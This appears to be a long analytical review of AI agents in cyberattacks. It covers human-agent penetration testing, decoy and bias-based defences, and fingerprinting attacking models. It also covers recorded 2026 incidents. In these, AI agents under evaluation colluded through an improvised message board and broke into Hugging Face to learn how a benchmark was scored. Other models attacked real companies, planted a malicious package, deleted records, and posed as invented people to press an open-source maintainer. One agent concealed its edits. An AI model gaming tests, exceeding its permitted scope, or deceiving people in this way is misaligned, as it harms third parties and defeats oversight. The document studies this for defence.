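In *Beyond Automation*, the 20 assisted testers intervened 1,131 times. The agent stayed on its current path after 65% of these interventions, switched to another path after 31%, and added a direction to its search after about 4%. When a tester specified the next step or set a limit, the path changed 44.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for other interventions. Testers may have given these instructions more often when a change was already due, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

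In two cases, the tester's willingness to doubt the agent mattered, and no technical insight was needed. One agent reported that it had exhausted the possible attacks without getting control of a machine. The tester told it to look more widely, and it found another foothold and got into the internal network. Another tester accepted the agent's judgement that there was nowhere left to go, and stopped.

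*Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) describes how the security firm Calif turned a flaw in the nginx web server into an attack. Human experts contributed more specific ideas in this case. Calif's researchers chose which obstacle to work on, and Claude did the detailed work. They write that Claude could test their ideas faster than they could, "but it didn't generate them".

### Kettle's test of new techniques

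James Kettle, director of research at the web-security company PortSwigger, set out to find where autonomous research would fail. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes the results, which he presented at the Black Hat conference in August. He chose desync attacks because he had studied them for four years and would recognise an old idea. Many websites pass visitors' requests from a front-end server to a back-end server over a shared connection. In a desync attack, the two servers treat a request as ending at different points, so the attacker's request can interfere with the next visitor's.

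Kettle first tested whether models could reinvent a technique that he had devised but never published. The best models of the time never did when he asked a general question. A narrower question raised the success rate to 5%. He then added a hint based on the older idea that had inspired him, and the rate fell to zero because the models focused on the wrong part of the hint. When he repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before publication, the hint raised the rate to 30%.

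The full system, called the HTTP Terminator, rarely produced new ideas at first, and many of its ideas seemed to come from Kettle's own earlier work. One would expect such repetition from asking a model the same question many times. To counter it, Kettle gave the model a different fragment of a technical specification each time. According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), 138 specifications yielded 15,000 fragments and 30,000 candidate attacks. The system tested these on websites whose owners had authorised such research, and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems.

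The candidate that worked on the most systems came from a sentence about servers' replies that Kettle says he "would never have paid much attention" to. It exposed more than 200 websites. The form the model proposed didn't work on any of them, but the system's automatic testing found that a simpler, standard form of the attack did. Much of the success therefore came from trying a very large number of ideas against real servers, with the model supplying unusual starting points.

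The system was weaker at building on its discoveries. It made useful small connections but, in Kettle's judgement, struggled with broader ones that he could see. The most important idea came from one of its attempts to explain a finding. Servers often use the same code to read requests and replies, so sending a request may let an attacker reach features meant only for replies. The model made this connection only sometimes, and Kettle recognised its importance and validated it. He named it Shared-Parser Confusion and writes that "neither of us would have discovered it alone". The closest published work he could find was about a single server product.

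Kettle, whose employer sells web-testing software, says AI can "Absolutely" do novel security research autonomously. His evidence supports this for new variants of a known type of attack, but the broader idea also needed his input. He designed the system around his own research method, chose the subject and judged what counted as new. A researcher without his background might have overlooked the best result or mistaken old techniques for new ones, a mistake he warns about.

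### Flaws that people had missed

Many more cases from 2026 involve new flaws of familiar types. Willison (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Simecek and colleagues work at AISLE, whose LLM-based system had been credited with finding 287 publicly catalogued flaws by July. These were in 78 projects, many of which had been through years of human review and automated testing. In a later post, Willison (2026) says the PostgreSQL database's yearly release was delayed by two months, mainly because of a flood of security issues reported with AI.

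People had missed these flaws, but the 95 in the HoF-Bench set all fit into 39 existing categories in the standard list of software weaknesses. The most common were among the best-known kinds of web flaw. The AI found new instances of familiar programming mistakes. People might have found more of them if they had spent as much time on each file, but maintainers were not going to pay for that.

How much this depends on the newest models is also in dispute. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher says he replicated such discoveries with ordinary commercial models and his own harness. The discoveries that prompted his work included a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system dating from 1998. If he is right, more attackers can find such flaws than the restrictions on the strongest models would suggest. His argument gives no reason to doubt that AI makes these discoveries.

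A case from June 2026 falls between a new flaw and a new technique. Zero Hunt's *HTTP/2 Bomb (CVE-2026-49975)* (2026) describes how Codex combined two techniques, each about ten years old, to take several widely used web servers offline. Nobody had published the combination, though this claim deserves some caution because Zero Hunt is a security vendor retelling another firm's disclosure. New combinations may still be the most relevant kind of novelty for defenders, because a catalogue such as ATT&CK can list both techniques without showing that they work together.

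None of these cases involved a new route across a company's network. In the office, a new flaw in the web server's software would give attackers another way to reach the file server, but they would still find the same password there.

### Fewer unaided humans to compare with

In the *Beyond Automation* survey, 159 of the 167 respondents (95%) had used LLM-based tools for penetration testing in the previous twelve months. About 90% used them in more than a quarter of their projects. The share could be quite different elsewhere, because respondents volunteered through security communities, only 62% worked in security roles, and almost all the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China. Even a much lower share would mean that many attack routes now recorded as human were partly determined by a model.

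This also complicates the comparison between the 40 testers. Yu and colleagues had to forbid half of them from using LLMs, and if those testers normally relied on them, they may have performed worse than people who had never used LLMs. Happe and Cito's 2023 interviews may be closer to an unaided baseline, but they contain only what twelve testers said about their work, with no logs of the routes they took.

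## How decoys and psychological defences work on agents and on humans

Defenders can try to influence which routes an attacker takes. In the six-machine office, the administrator could leave a false database password in the shared folder, or add a seventh machine that looks like an old copy of the payroll database. No employee has a reason to use either, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. The fake database can also take up time the intruder could have spent on the real one.

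Decoys like these only work if the attacker notices them, believes they are real and finds them worth pursuing. Researchers have therefore looked for predictable errors of judgement in attackers, and until recently they studied people almost entirely. *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as usability advice in reverse, since a defender can do the opposite of what a usability guideline recommends to make a system harder for an intruder to work with.

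### Four biases

Most of the experiments try to exploit one or more of these biases:

- Base-rate neglect is judging by a striking detail while ignoring how common something is. An attacker finds a ten-year-old program on a fully updated server and attacks it without wondering why it is there.
- The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of the effort already spent on it. An attacker who has tried for three hours to open a locked file keeps trying, although a better target has turned up.
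- Anchoring is relying too much on the first information received. An attacker who hears early on that the payroll is on the file server keeps searching there after finding signs that it has moved.
- Loss aversion is minding a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. An attacker who controls one laptop passes up a promising move because it might cost them the laptop.

Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 updated servers still run a forgotten old program, and the defender puts fake copies of it on another 40. If an attacker finds one of these programs, the chance that it is real is 10 in 50, or 20%. An attacker who neglects the base rate sees an easy way in and is almost certain that the program is real.

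Beltz and colleagues express the sunk cost fallacy as a rule. The attacker continues as long as the expected future reward, minus the effort still required, is at least −λ times the effort already spent. If λ is zero, past effort makes no difference and the attacker stops as soon as they expect a net loss from continuing. If λ is 0.5 and the attacker has already spent three hours, they stop only when they expect a net loss equivalent to more than another hour and a half.

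### Experiments on human attackers

In 2019, Robert Gutzwiller and his colleagues reported signs of anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy among professional red-teamers. According to Bhat and colleagues, a later analysis of 139 professionals in a two-day experiment found extensive evidence of framing effects and confirmation bias. Framing effects occur when people react differently to the same facts depending on how they are presented, and confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Experiments by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and others found that decoys confused human attackers, prolonged their attacks and sometimes kept them from reaching their goal.

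IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, then funded ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses), a programme that aimed to turn such findings into working defences. The programme has since ended.

One of its experiments tested base-rate neglect. Bhat and colleagues paid 33 skilled attackers $150 an hour to steal files from a simulated company. In each of two one-hour sessions, the attackers started from a machine inside the network that could reach two servers. Both servers looked up to date, but one ran a program that was badly out of place and easy to exploit. This server held only irrelevant files in one session, while in the other the researchers added about 20 files that resembled those the attackers were looking for.

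With the added files, the median number of contacts with the out-of-place server rose from 40 to 104, and the attackers copied slightly more of the irrelevant files. The bait made the attackers noisier but did not measurably reduce their theft of the real target files. The time they spent exploiting the server rose by about half. Bhat and colleagues call this increase marginally significant, but its p-value of 0.14 exceeds the 0.1 limit they had set for that term.

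It is also doubtful how much of this was base-rate neglect. The out-of-place server was there in both sessions, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of adding attractive files. Attackers who did worse on a questionnaire about base rates were no more affected than the others. Later, 23 of the 33 attackers estimated how many of 1,000 updated Windows servers would have each program, and the median answers for two of the programs were 20 and 50. So most of them knew the software was rare and attacked it anyway, which may have been sensible, since the flaw worked and took little effort to try.

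Even in the session without bait, the median attacker contacted the odd server 40 times, and one contact is enough to raise an alarm.

GAMBiT, another ReSCIND project, tested several biases together over a longer period. Beltz and colleagues had 61 people each spend two days attacking a simulated small-business network. Two groups, of 19 and 22 people, faced what the researchers call triggers, and a control group of 20 attacked the same network without them. One trigger was a set of accounts with administrator-style names but no administrator rights. Another was a note offering a password as a quick but risky alternative to a slower, more dependable route. A third was a password-protected decoy file meant to draw people into wasting more and more effort.

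For each of the five most common triggers, between 56% and 71% of the people who came across it interacted with it. The control group sent 67.8% of its commands to machines on the true attack path, compared with 49.5% for the second trigger group. The trigger group also set off more alerts on one early machine. These effects are fairly large, but the two groups took part a few months apart, so the triggers may not account for all of the difference.

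The effect on the attackers' progress was less clear. The control group got further, but the p-value of 0.0495 was barely under the usual threshold of 0.05, and most participants never got beyond the second of 12 stages. Several triggers had no clear effect individually. For example, people who encountered the fake administrator accounts didn't take measurably longer to first try to gain higher privileges. Beltz and colleagues concede that targeting accounts with "admin" in the name is rational, because real administrator accounts often have it.

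The note with the risky shortcut seems to have worked best. Beltz and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, since the slow route would feel like a loss of time, but the simpler explanation is that people like shortcuts. In their software for detecting biases, however, they assumed that a loss-averse attacker avoids risk. If the same bias can explain both taking and avoiding risks, it doesn't help much in predicting what an attacker will do.

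A smaller study, *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of loss aversion on attackers' decisions. It analysed 17 university students who attacked a series of websites. After each success, the students could stop and keep their winnings or continue and risk losing them, though all of them actually received $50.

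The students were more affected by satisfaction of search, a radiology term for missing a second abnormality after finding a first. On a website with eight weaknesses, those who showed this bias found 25% fewer flags than those who didn't. People who stop early will naturally find fewer flags, so this result shows how many fewer but doesn't establish that a defender can cause the bias. The students also tended to look for the same type of weakness repeatedly.

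Together, the human experiments give good evidence that planted material can waste an attacker's effort and make them more visible. They give weaker evidence that it stops the theft, or that the named bias is the reason it works.

### The same tests on people and an agent

GrammaTech, a software security company that took part in ReSCIND, gave human penetration testers and an LLM agent the same simulated attack. *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM* (Inoue and Fry, 2026) tested 13 biases and related effects, including base-rate neglect, sunk cost and anchoring, but not loss aversion. It found that the humans and the agent differed in both their susceptibility to these effects and their hacking success.

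GrammaTech's *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers* reports that the agent appeared much more prone to base-rate neglect than the people, focusing on immediate signals and ignoring background probabilities. An old program on an updated server should therefore attract an agent at least as strongly as a person.

Two other defences worked on the human testers but failed on the agent. One recorded when a visitor opened a section of a web page that was hidden by default. The testers mostly looked at the visible page and opened a hidden section only when it seemed useful, so opening one revealed something about their goals. The agent read the page's entire source code, including the hidden sections, as soon as the page loaded, so it never needed to open them.

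The other defence was a harshly worded pop-up that appeared when the attacker took a particular action. It was based on the hot stove effect, in which one bad experience puts a person off an option for good. The pop-up could divert human testers from what they were doing, but the agent read the warning in the page's code before taking the action and ignored it. The agent also worked much faster than a person and, in Inoue and Fry's words, "has no concept of time".

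This is the most direct comparison available, but the published abstract and blog post give no sample sizes, effect sizes or model name. Readers can't tell how many runs "much more susceptible" is based on or how recent the model was. The researchers also tested sunk cost and anchoring, but the abstract doesn't give those results.

The results also have more than one possible explanation. The pop-up may have failed because the page delivered the warning too early, in which case a server that sent it only after the action might get a different response. An agent may attack an unlikely target because it misjudged the odds, or because the attempt takes so little time. If a person needs an hour to investigate an odd server and an agent needs thirty seconds, the agent can try many more unlikely targets. Either way the agent touches the decoy, which is enough for a defender who only wants an alarm.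 The reason matters more to a defender who wants to keep the agent occupied, because an agent making a quick attempt may leave as soon as it fails.

### Decoys built for agents

Agents did often leave in the *AgentSnare* tests (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the PentestGPT agent with four different models against each of 15 web applications with known flaws, for a total of 60 combinations. The agent had three attempts per combination and up to 200 tool calls per attempt. The researchers counted an application as exploited if any of the three attempts succeeded.

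| Defence | Combinations exploited, of 60 | Share of the agent's tool calls spent on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 13 fixed items, such as misleading files and planted instructions | 29 | Not measured |
| Cowrie, a ready-made fake system | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd, a fake system with replies from a language model | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% |

None of the 13 fixed items prevented an exploit. The agent ignored six of them because they had nothing to do with what it was trying at the time. It dropped five more after one or two checks, and passed over the last two because it already had a working attack. Giving up so quickly is nearly the opposite of the sunk cost fallacy, but agents don't always do it. In Wiz's investigation, an agent made about 500 tool calls in three folders that led nowhere.

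AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, builds its fake environment while the agent explores it. When the agent looks at something that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates it to fit what the agent has seen and seems to be looking for. Ordinary software stores the result so that the agent gets a consistent answer if it checks again. The real application stays in place with its flaw, and the agent still sent some of its requests there. But in 648 of its 724 claims to have completed the task (about 90%), the agent relied on evidence from the decoy, apparently without recognising it as fake.

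Decoys seem to work much better when their replies are consistent. In a further test with another model as the attacker, the agent exploited six of the 15 applications with no defence. It exploited four when a large language model made up the decoy's replies one at a time without storing them, one when the same model used the storage software, and none against the full AgentSnare system. A human attacker would also notice a file whose contents changed between visits, so consistency may matter against people too, although the researchers tested only agents.

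Some agents can recognise decoys. AgentSnare was also tested against an agent designed to do so, which still exploited none of the 15 applications. This is a weak test, because the same agent exploited only three of them with no defence. Against AgentSnare, it spent about 40% of its tool calls on the decoy but was more careful about what it reported. Decoy evidence was the basis for 78% of its claims, compared with 97% for an unwarned agent using the same model.

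A similar system had much less success. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, put a decoy beside a real flaw in a single web application and let eight publicly available agents attack it. Each agent ran three times with each of two models, giving 48 runs per condition. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 runs with no defence, 44 with a fixed decoy and 38 with AgentTrap, which adjusts its replies to the agent's behaviour.

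The agents in the AgentTrap tests succeeded almost every time without a decoy, so the real flaw was presumably easy to find and exploit, and a decoy can do little once an attacker has got in. The applications in the AgentSnare tests were harder, which gave the decoy more time to work. AgentTrap's results also varied widely between agents, which the average doesn't show. Two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent, account for six of the eight prevented attacks. Both failed in every run on a small DeepSeek model. Claude Code succeeded in every run, with or without the decoy.

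If copies of one model tend to behave alike, a decoy that fools or fails to fool one copy will probably have the same result with many others. A defender could therefore test the decoy on the agent in advance, which is hardly possible with human intruders. But new models appear every few months, and the defender would need to repeat the test for each one.

Fixed decoys may still be useful for delaying agents. Wang, Yu and Sun found that a fixed decoy stopped few attacks but was a simple and effective way to make agents use more time and tokens. Agents have no sense of urgency for defenders to exploit, but their operators have to pay for the extra tokens.

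### Recognising the model and the harness

A decoy can also reveal what kind of attacker is using it. Agents and people behave differently even on ordinary web tasks. In *FP-Agent* (2026), seven AI browsing agents and a group of people booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a specially built website. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the people, and the agents from each other. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) identified which of 14 models was behind a browsing agent, assuming the website had already classified the visitor as a machine.

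These were harmless tasks in a web browser. Attack agents mostly work through text commands, so there may be no mouse movements to measure. A system called Trace identifies the model family from the commands instead, and it was right in 98% of sessions in which agents attacked a honeypot. However, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that Trace had to choose among only seven models, one from each family. All the sessions used the same CTF-like scenario, and Trace was tested on the same kind of sessions it had learned from.

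Pasquini and colleagues tackled a harder problem, with 15 models, several of them closely related, and seven kinds of attack task. Their system, Shibboleth, consists of fake services that offer something an intruder wants, such as passwords, in return for information. One service opens a connection only after the visitor names the model it is using. It then requests pieces of writing that a real company might require, such as a log entry for a planned change, before it releases the passwords. The system compares the style of this writing with samples from known models to identify which one wrote it.

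On the two services that collected both names and writing, the system identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. This held for harnesses or kinds of task that the system had not seen before.

The names that agents declared were enough to identify the model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the service. Writing style alone identified it in 45% of runs on one service and 54% on the other. This is far better than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time, but far below the 98% reported for Trace. The two systems analysed different kinds of behaviour, so the gap doesn't prove that commands are less revealing in a broader test. It does suggest that Trace's accuracy would fall below 98% with a realistic mix of models, tasks and harnesses.

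An attacker can tell an agent to lie about its name. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models this instruction, the declared name was correct in 8% of runs, down from 95%. Writing style still identified the model correctly in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. Because the agents' writing style changed little, the researchers could recover most of the lost accuracy by distrusting any name for which they had no writing sample.

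Some agents gave false names without being told to. In about a third of all runs, the agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different model names, including its real one. A person would probably not do this by hand.

To identify the harness, the researchers used a different service that measured how the attacker's software handled its requests. For example, harnesses differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once. The system picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. The model affects this behaviour less than the harness does, but one of the four harnesses ran with only one model, so the test couldn't fully separate their effects in that case.

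Every attacker in the Shibboleth tests was an agent, so the results don't show how often the system would mistake a person for a model. Identifying the model and harness also doesn't reveal who is responsible. Criminal groups that use the same agent may look like one attacker, and a group that switches models may look like a new one.

### Which defences carry over from people to agents

Defences that depend on how a person experiences an attack are the most likely to fail on agents. The pop-up worked only if it surprised somebody, and the hidden sections worked only if somebody opened them. Defences that rely on tiredness are probably in this group too. One GAMBiT participant fell for more triggers on the second day, and Beltz and colleagues say fatigue, frustration and time pressure may have been the cause. An agent doesn't get tired or frustrated, although its working memory can fill up.

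Fake resources that no legitimate user would touch should work well against both humans and agents, at least as alarms. Human attackers contacted the odd server dozens of times even though it held no bait, and GrammaTech's agent seems to have been even less suspicious than its human testers. Keeping the attacker busy is harder. The fixed decoys that distracted people in GAMBiT resemble those that agents abandoned after one or two checks, so a defender probably needs a decoy that responds to an agent to keep it occupied. No one has yet published figures for the same decoy against both skilled people and current agents.

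Some defences only make sense against machines, such as asking a visitor which language model it uses or planting instructions for the model to read. Planted instructions now look like the weaker choice. Pasquini and colleagues placed a message on a server that told the agent to report its identity, and none of 30 runs produced the model's true name. The service that asked for the name as part of connecting got it in 14 of 15 runs. AgentTrap went further and asked agents for an API key, a password-like code for an online service, from the attacker's own machine. It got a key in 9 of 48 runs, all nine with CAI or PentestAgent.

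Pasquini and colleagues expect deceptions like these to work less well as they become public, so they built a set of agents that designs new traps, tests them on other agents and then asks those agents whether they suspected anything.

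## What recorded intrusions by AI agents looked like

In the decoy experiments, researchers chose the network, the goal and the traps. Recorded intrusions can show what agents do when nobody has set up the target for them. The most detailed record is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to attack it.

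### Four and a half days at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to have no access to the public internet and no contact with each other, but they got around both restrictions.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in but did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the models involved as its own. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

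The company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily numbers.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face and a way to send instructions |
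| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Gaining higher privileges and moving through the production systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code with stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

That is an average of one action every 22 seconds overall, and one every 11 seconds on 11 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside server that the agents used as a base, so the count probably leaves out some actions they took elsewhere.

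In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 workers, the programs that process datasets for the site. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of source code. By Hugging Face's account, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

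### What the agents were after

Hugging Face inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt by the agents to cheat on their test by stealing the solutions. Schneier (2026) reprints the company's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

Later evidence supports the claim that the agents were cheating but suggests a slightly different motive. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks, so that they could pass without a real solution. Finding ready-made answers was less important, partly because many agents were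 already confident that their tasks had none.

They had some reason to think so. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face was looking at logs from one base, so its timeline understandably refers to "the agent", but the intruder was a large group. One agent sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on.

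METR found from the agents' reasoning that they recognised attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. By contrast, in early press coverage in July, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

### How the attack compares with a human one

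The techniques were mostly familiar. Willison describes "a classic attack pattern", in which the attackers set up a way to control compromised machines, did reconnaissance, gained higher privileges, copied data and cleaned up. An analyst could probably match most of these steps to existing ATT&CK techniques. But the agents also found and used unreported flaws, which human testers seldom look for on an ordinary job.

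The agents searched very broadly, and according to Forlini, Hugging Face found that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents did show some caution. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that whenever they sent the cloud service a destructive command, they asked it only to simulate the result. But OpenAI's report shows that they did change other things, including a private source-code repository.

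As noze notes, the daily totals look like a human intrusion, with a slow search for a way in and then rapid progress. But the peak on 11 July partly reflects how many agents were running. METR's data show that OpenAI started new sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and that many runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

Much of the speed also came from the number of agents. An action every 11 seconds would be fast for one person, but not for hundreds of agents, which could work on many approaches at once and immediately share anything useful.

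The agents in this intrusion converged quickly, as the earlier experiments with agents that share discoveries would suggest. One agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it, and hundreds then dropped other work to join in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them soon took part. A single intrusion can't show how much agents vary from one attempt to the next.

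An agent had already searched Hugging Face in May, during a training exercise, when it couldn't find a file it needed. It reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. Similar models may have had the same idea, although training could also have reinforced it.

The agents differed most from human testers in which boundaries they respected. A human tester who couldn't solve an exercise might ask for help, give up or look for the answer online. Very few would break into another company's production systems to find out how the exercise was marked, as the agents did.

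### Whether a human team could have done the same

Several security specialists think the incident has more to do with poor containment and ordinary weaknesses than with a new kind of attacker. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that it was "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and thinks that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. noze points out that a few configuration mistakes turned a limited compromise into a serious one, and that many companies have made similar mistakes. Hugging Face accepts that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws.

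Lorica (2026), however, argues in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that an agent can try thousands of paths and lose little by abandoning those that fail, whereas people have limited time and attention. Lorica also cites an estimate that the attackers in another intrusion did about two weeks' human work in less than ten hours. If two weeks means 80 working hours, this was at least eight times as fast. Nobody tested the two-week figure by having people attempt the same intrusion.

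The first view is convincing about the individual steps, but that doesn't mean a human team would have carried out this attack. A human tester would have had to choose a few of the paths, and might have lost motivation after a few days, as one of Happe and Cito's testers did. People also tend to protect their own results, while some of OpenAI's agents gathered information for the others even though they accepted that they would probably fail their own tasks by doing so. A human intruder with administrator access to Hugging Face would normally have wanted something to sell or spy on.

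The agents' improvisation is harder to classify. OpenAI says they combined publicly available tools in unexpected ways when a more direct approach was blocked. Skilled people do this too, but the agents could do it more often because they lost little when an idea failed.

These traits don't necessarily apply to AI agents in general. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. So the persistence and teamwork that seem least human came partly from that training.

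The harness and instructions also affected how often a model attacked systems outside its task. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the rate during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products instead of the test set-up.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed.

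In Anthropic's assessment, all four incidents began with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The model had to find a flag in a fictional company's network and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs, each by a single agent working for about 10 to 34 hours.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
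- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. It did this in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

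Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the attacks with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

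Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so these rates may not carry over to a live network.

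### Invented identities at the AI Security Institute

In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges it was comparing. The models had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in ten of these runs that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs. This suggests that the choice of model mattered a great deal, although many of the actions came from a single long effort by one agent.

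That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. According to Red Sky Alliance, the agent spent 34 hours on the project, whose only connection to the exercise was that its name shared a keyword with the fictional scenario.

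Human attackers also invent people to win a victim's trust, but AISI was surprised that an agent chose to do so without any instruction to deceive anyone. An experienced human tester would know that a stranger who maintains free software isn't part of a laboratory exercise.

AISI's agents also helped each other without direct contact. One left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Counting the ten runs as ten independent choices would therefore overstate the evidence.

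### A campaign with people in charge

In September 2025, a group linked to China used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, but people set its goals. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The agent did much of the work with existing open-source tools, and its operators wanted the targets' information, as human spies do. The campaign is therefore better evidence of how an agent organises an attack than of which paths it would choose on its own. Anthropic published little technical data about the campaign, so outside researchers can't reconstruct the agent's routes or check how often it got stuck.

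Human direction can come from one person. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes one operator who used two AI systems against nine government targets over about seven weeks. A traditional group might have divided the targets among several people, and a defender at one agency could easily have assumed that such a group was attacking.

### A different search or a different idea of the task

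In the incidents without human direction, the agents repeatedly attacked something outside their assigned target.

| Incident | Assigned task | What the agents attacked instead | What their reasoning indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Exploit a given flaw | Hugging Face, among others | They knew it was out of scope |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Find a flag | A software library and its users | It kept asserting that the systems were simulated |
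| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Find a flag | A company with a similar name | It knew the company was real but assumed it was in scope |
| Anthropic, research model | Find a flag | Other organisations' accounts | It thought the internet was a replica, then realised it was real |
| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | Solve a cyber range | An open-source project and other real targets | Unclear |

On a much smaller scale, an agent in the practice-website tests by Wiz Research and Irregular also attacked something outside its assigned target.

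Opus 4.7 seems to have misunderstood its task. Evidence about authorisation changed what it did, so a clearer briefing might have prevented the attack. Misunderstanding can't explain the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents knew they were going out of scope. Mythos 5 falls between the two, because it said it was in a simulation but mostly didn't change course when Anthropic gave it reasons to doubt this.

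Thinking of the agent as a planner helps to separate the possible explanations. Suppose the office with the six machines hires a testing firm, which hides a code word in the payroll database and asks an agent to retrieve it. If the agent's goal is to break into the database, it has the three routes through the office. If its goal is only to obtain the code word, it also has a fourth route through the testing firm's own records. The agent can attack a different organisation while using the same search method, because its goal has changed and nobody has ruled that organisation out.

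Some ExploitGym tasks had no known solution, which made routes other than the intended one more attractive. If the intended route cannot succeed, a planner that optimizes only for success will choose another route that might work.

Persistence also mattered. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, and that harder tasks could also make this more likely. Many agents therefore seem to have left the assigned target after the permitted routes had failed. A person who gave up after a few hours would never have reached that point. In some of AISI's runs, a configuration mistake similarly made the agent think it had to go beyond the task. In others, the agent went outside the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve it properly.

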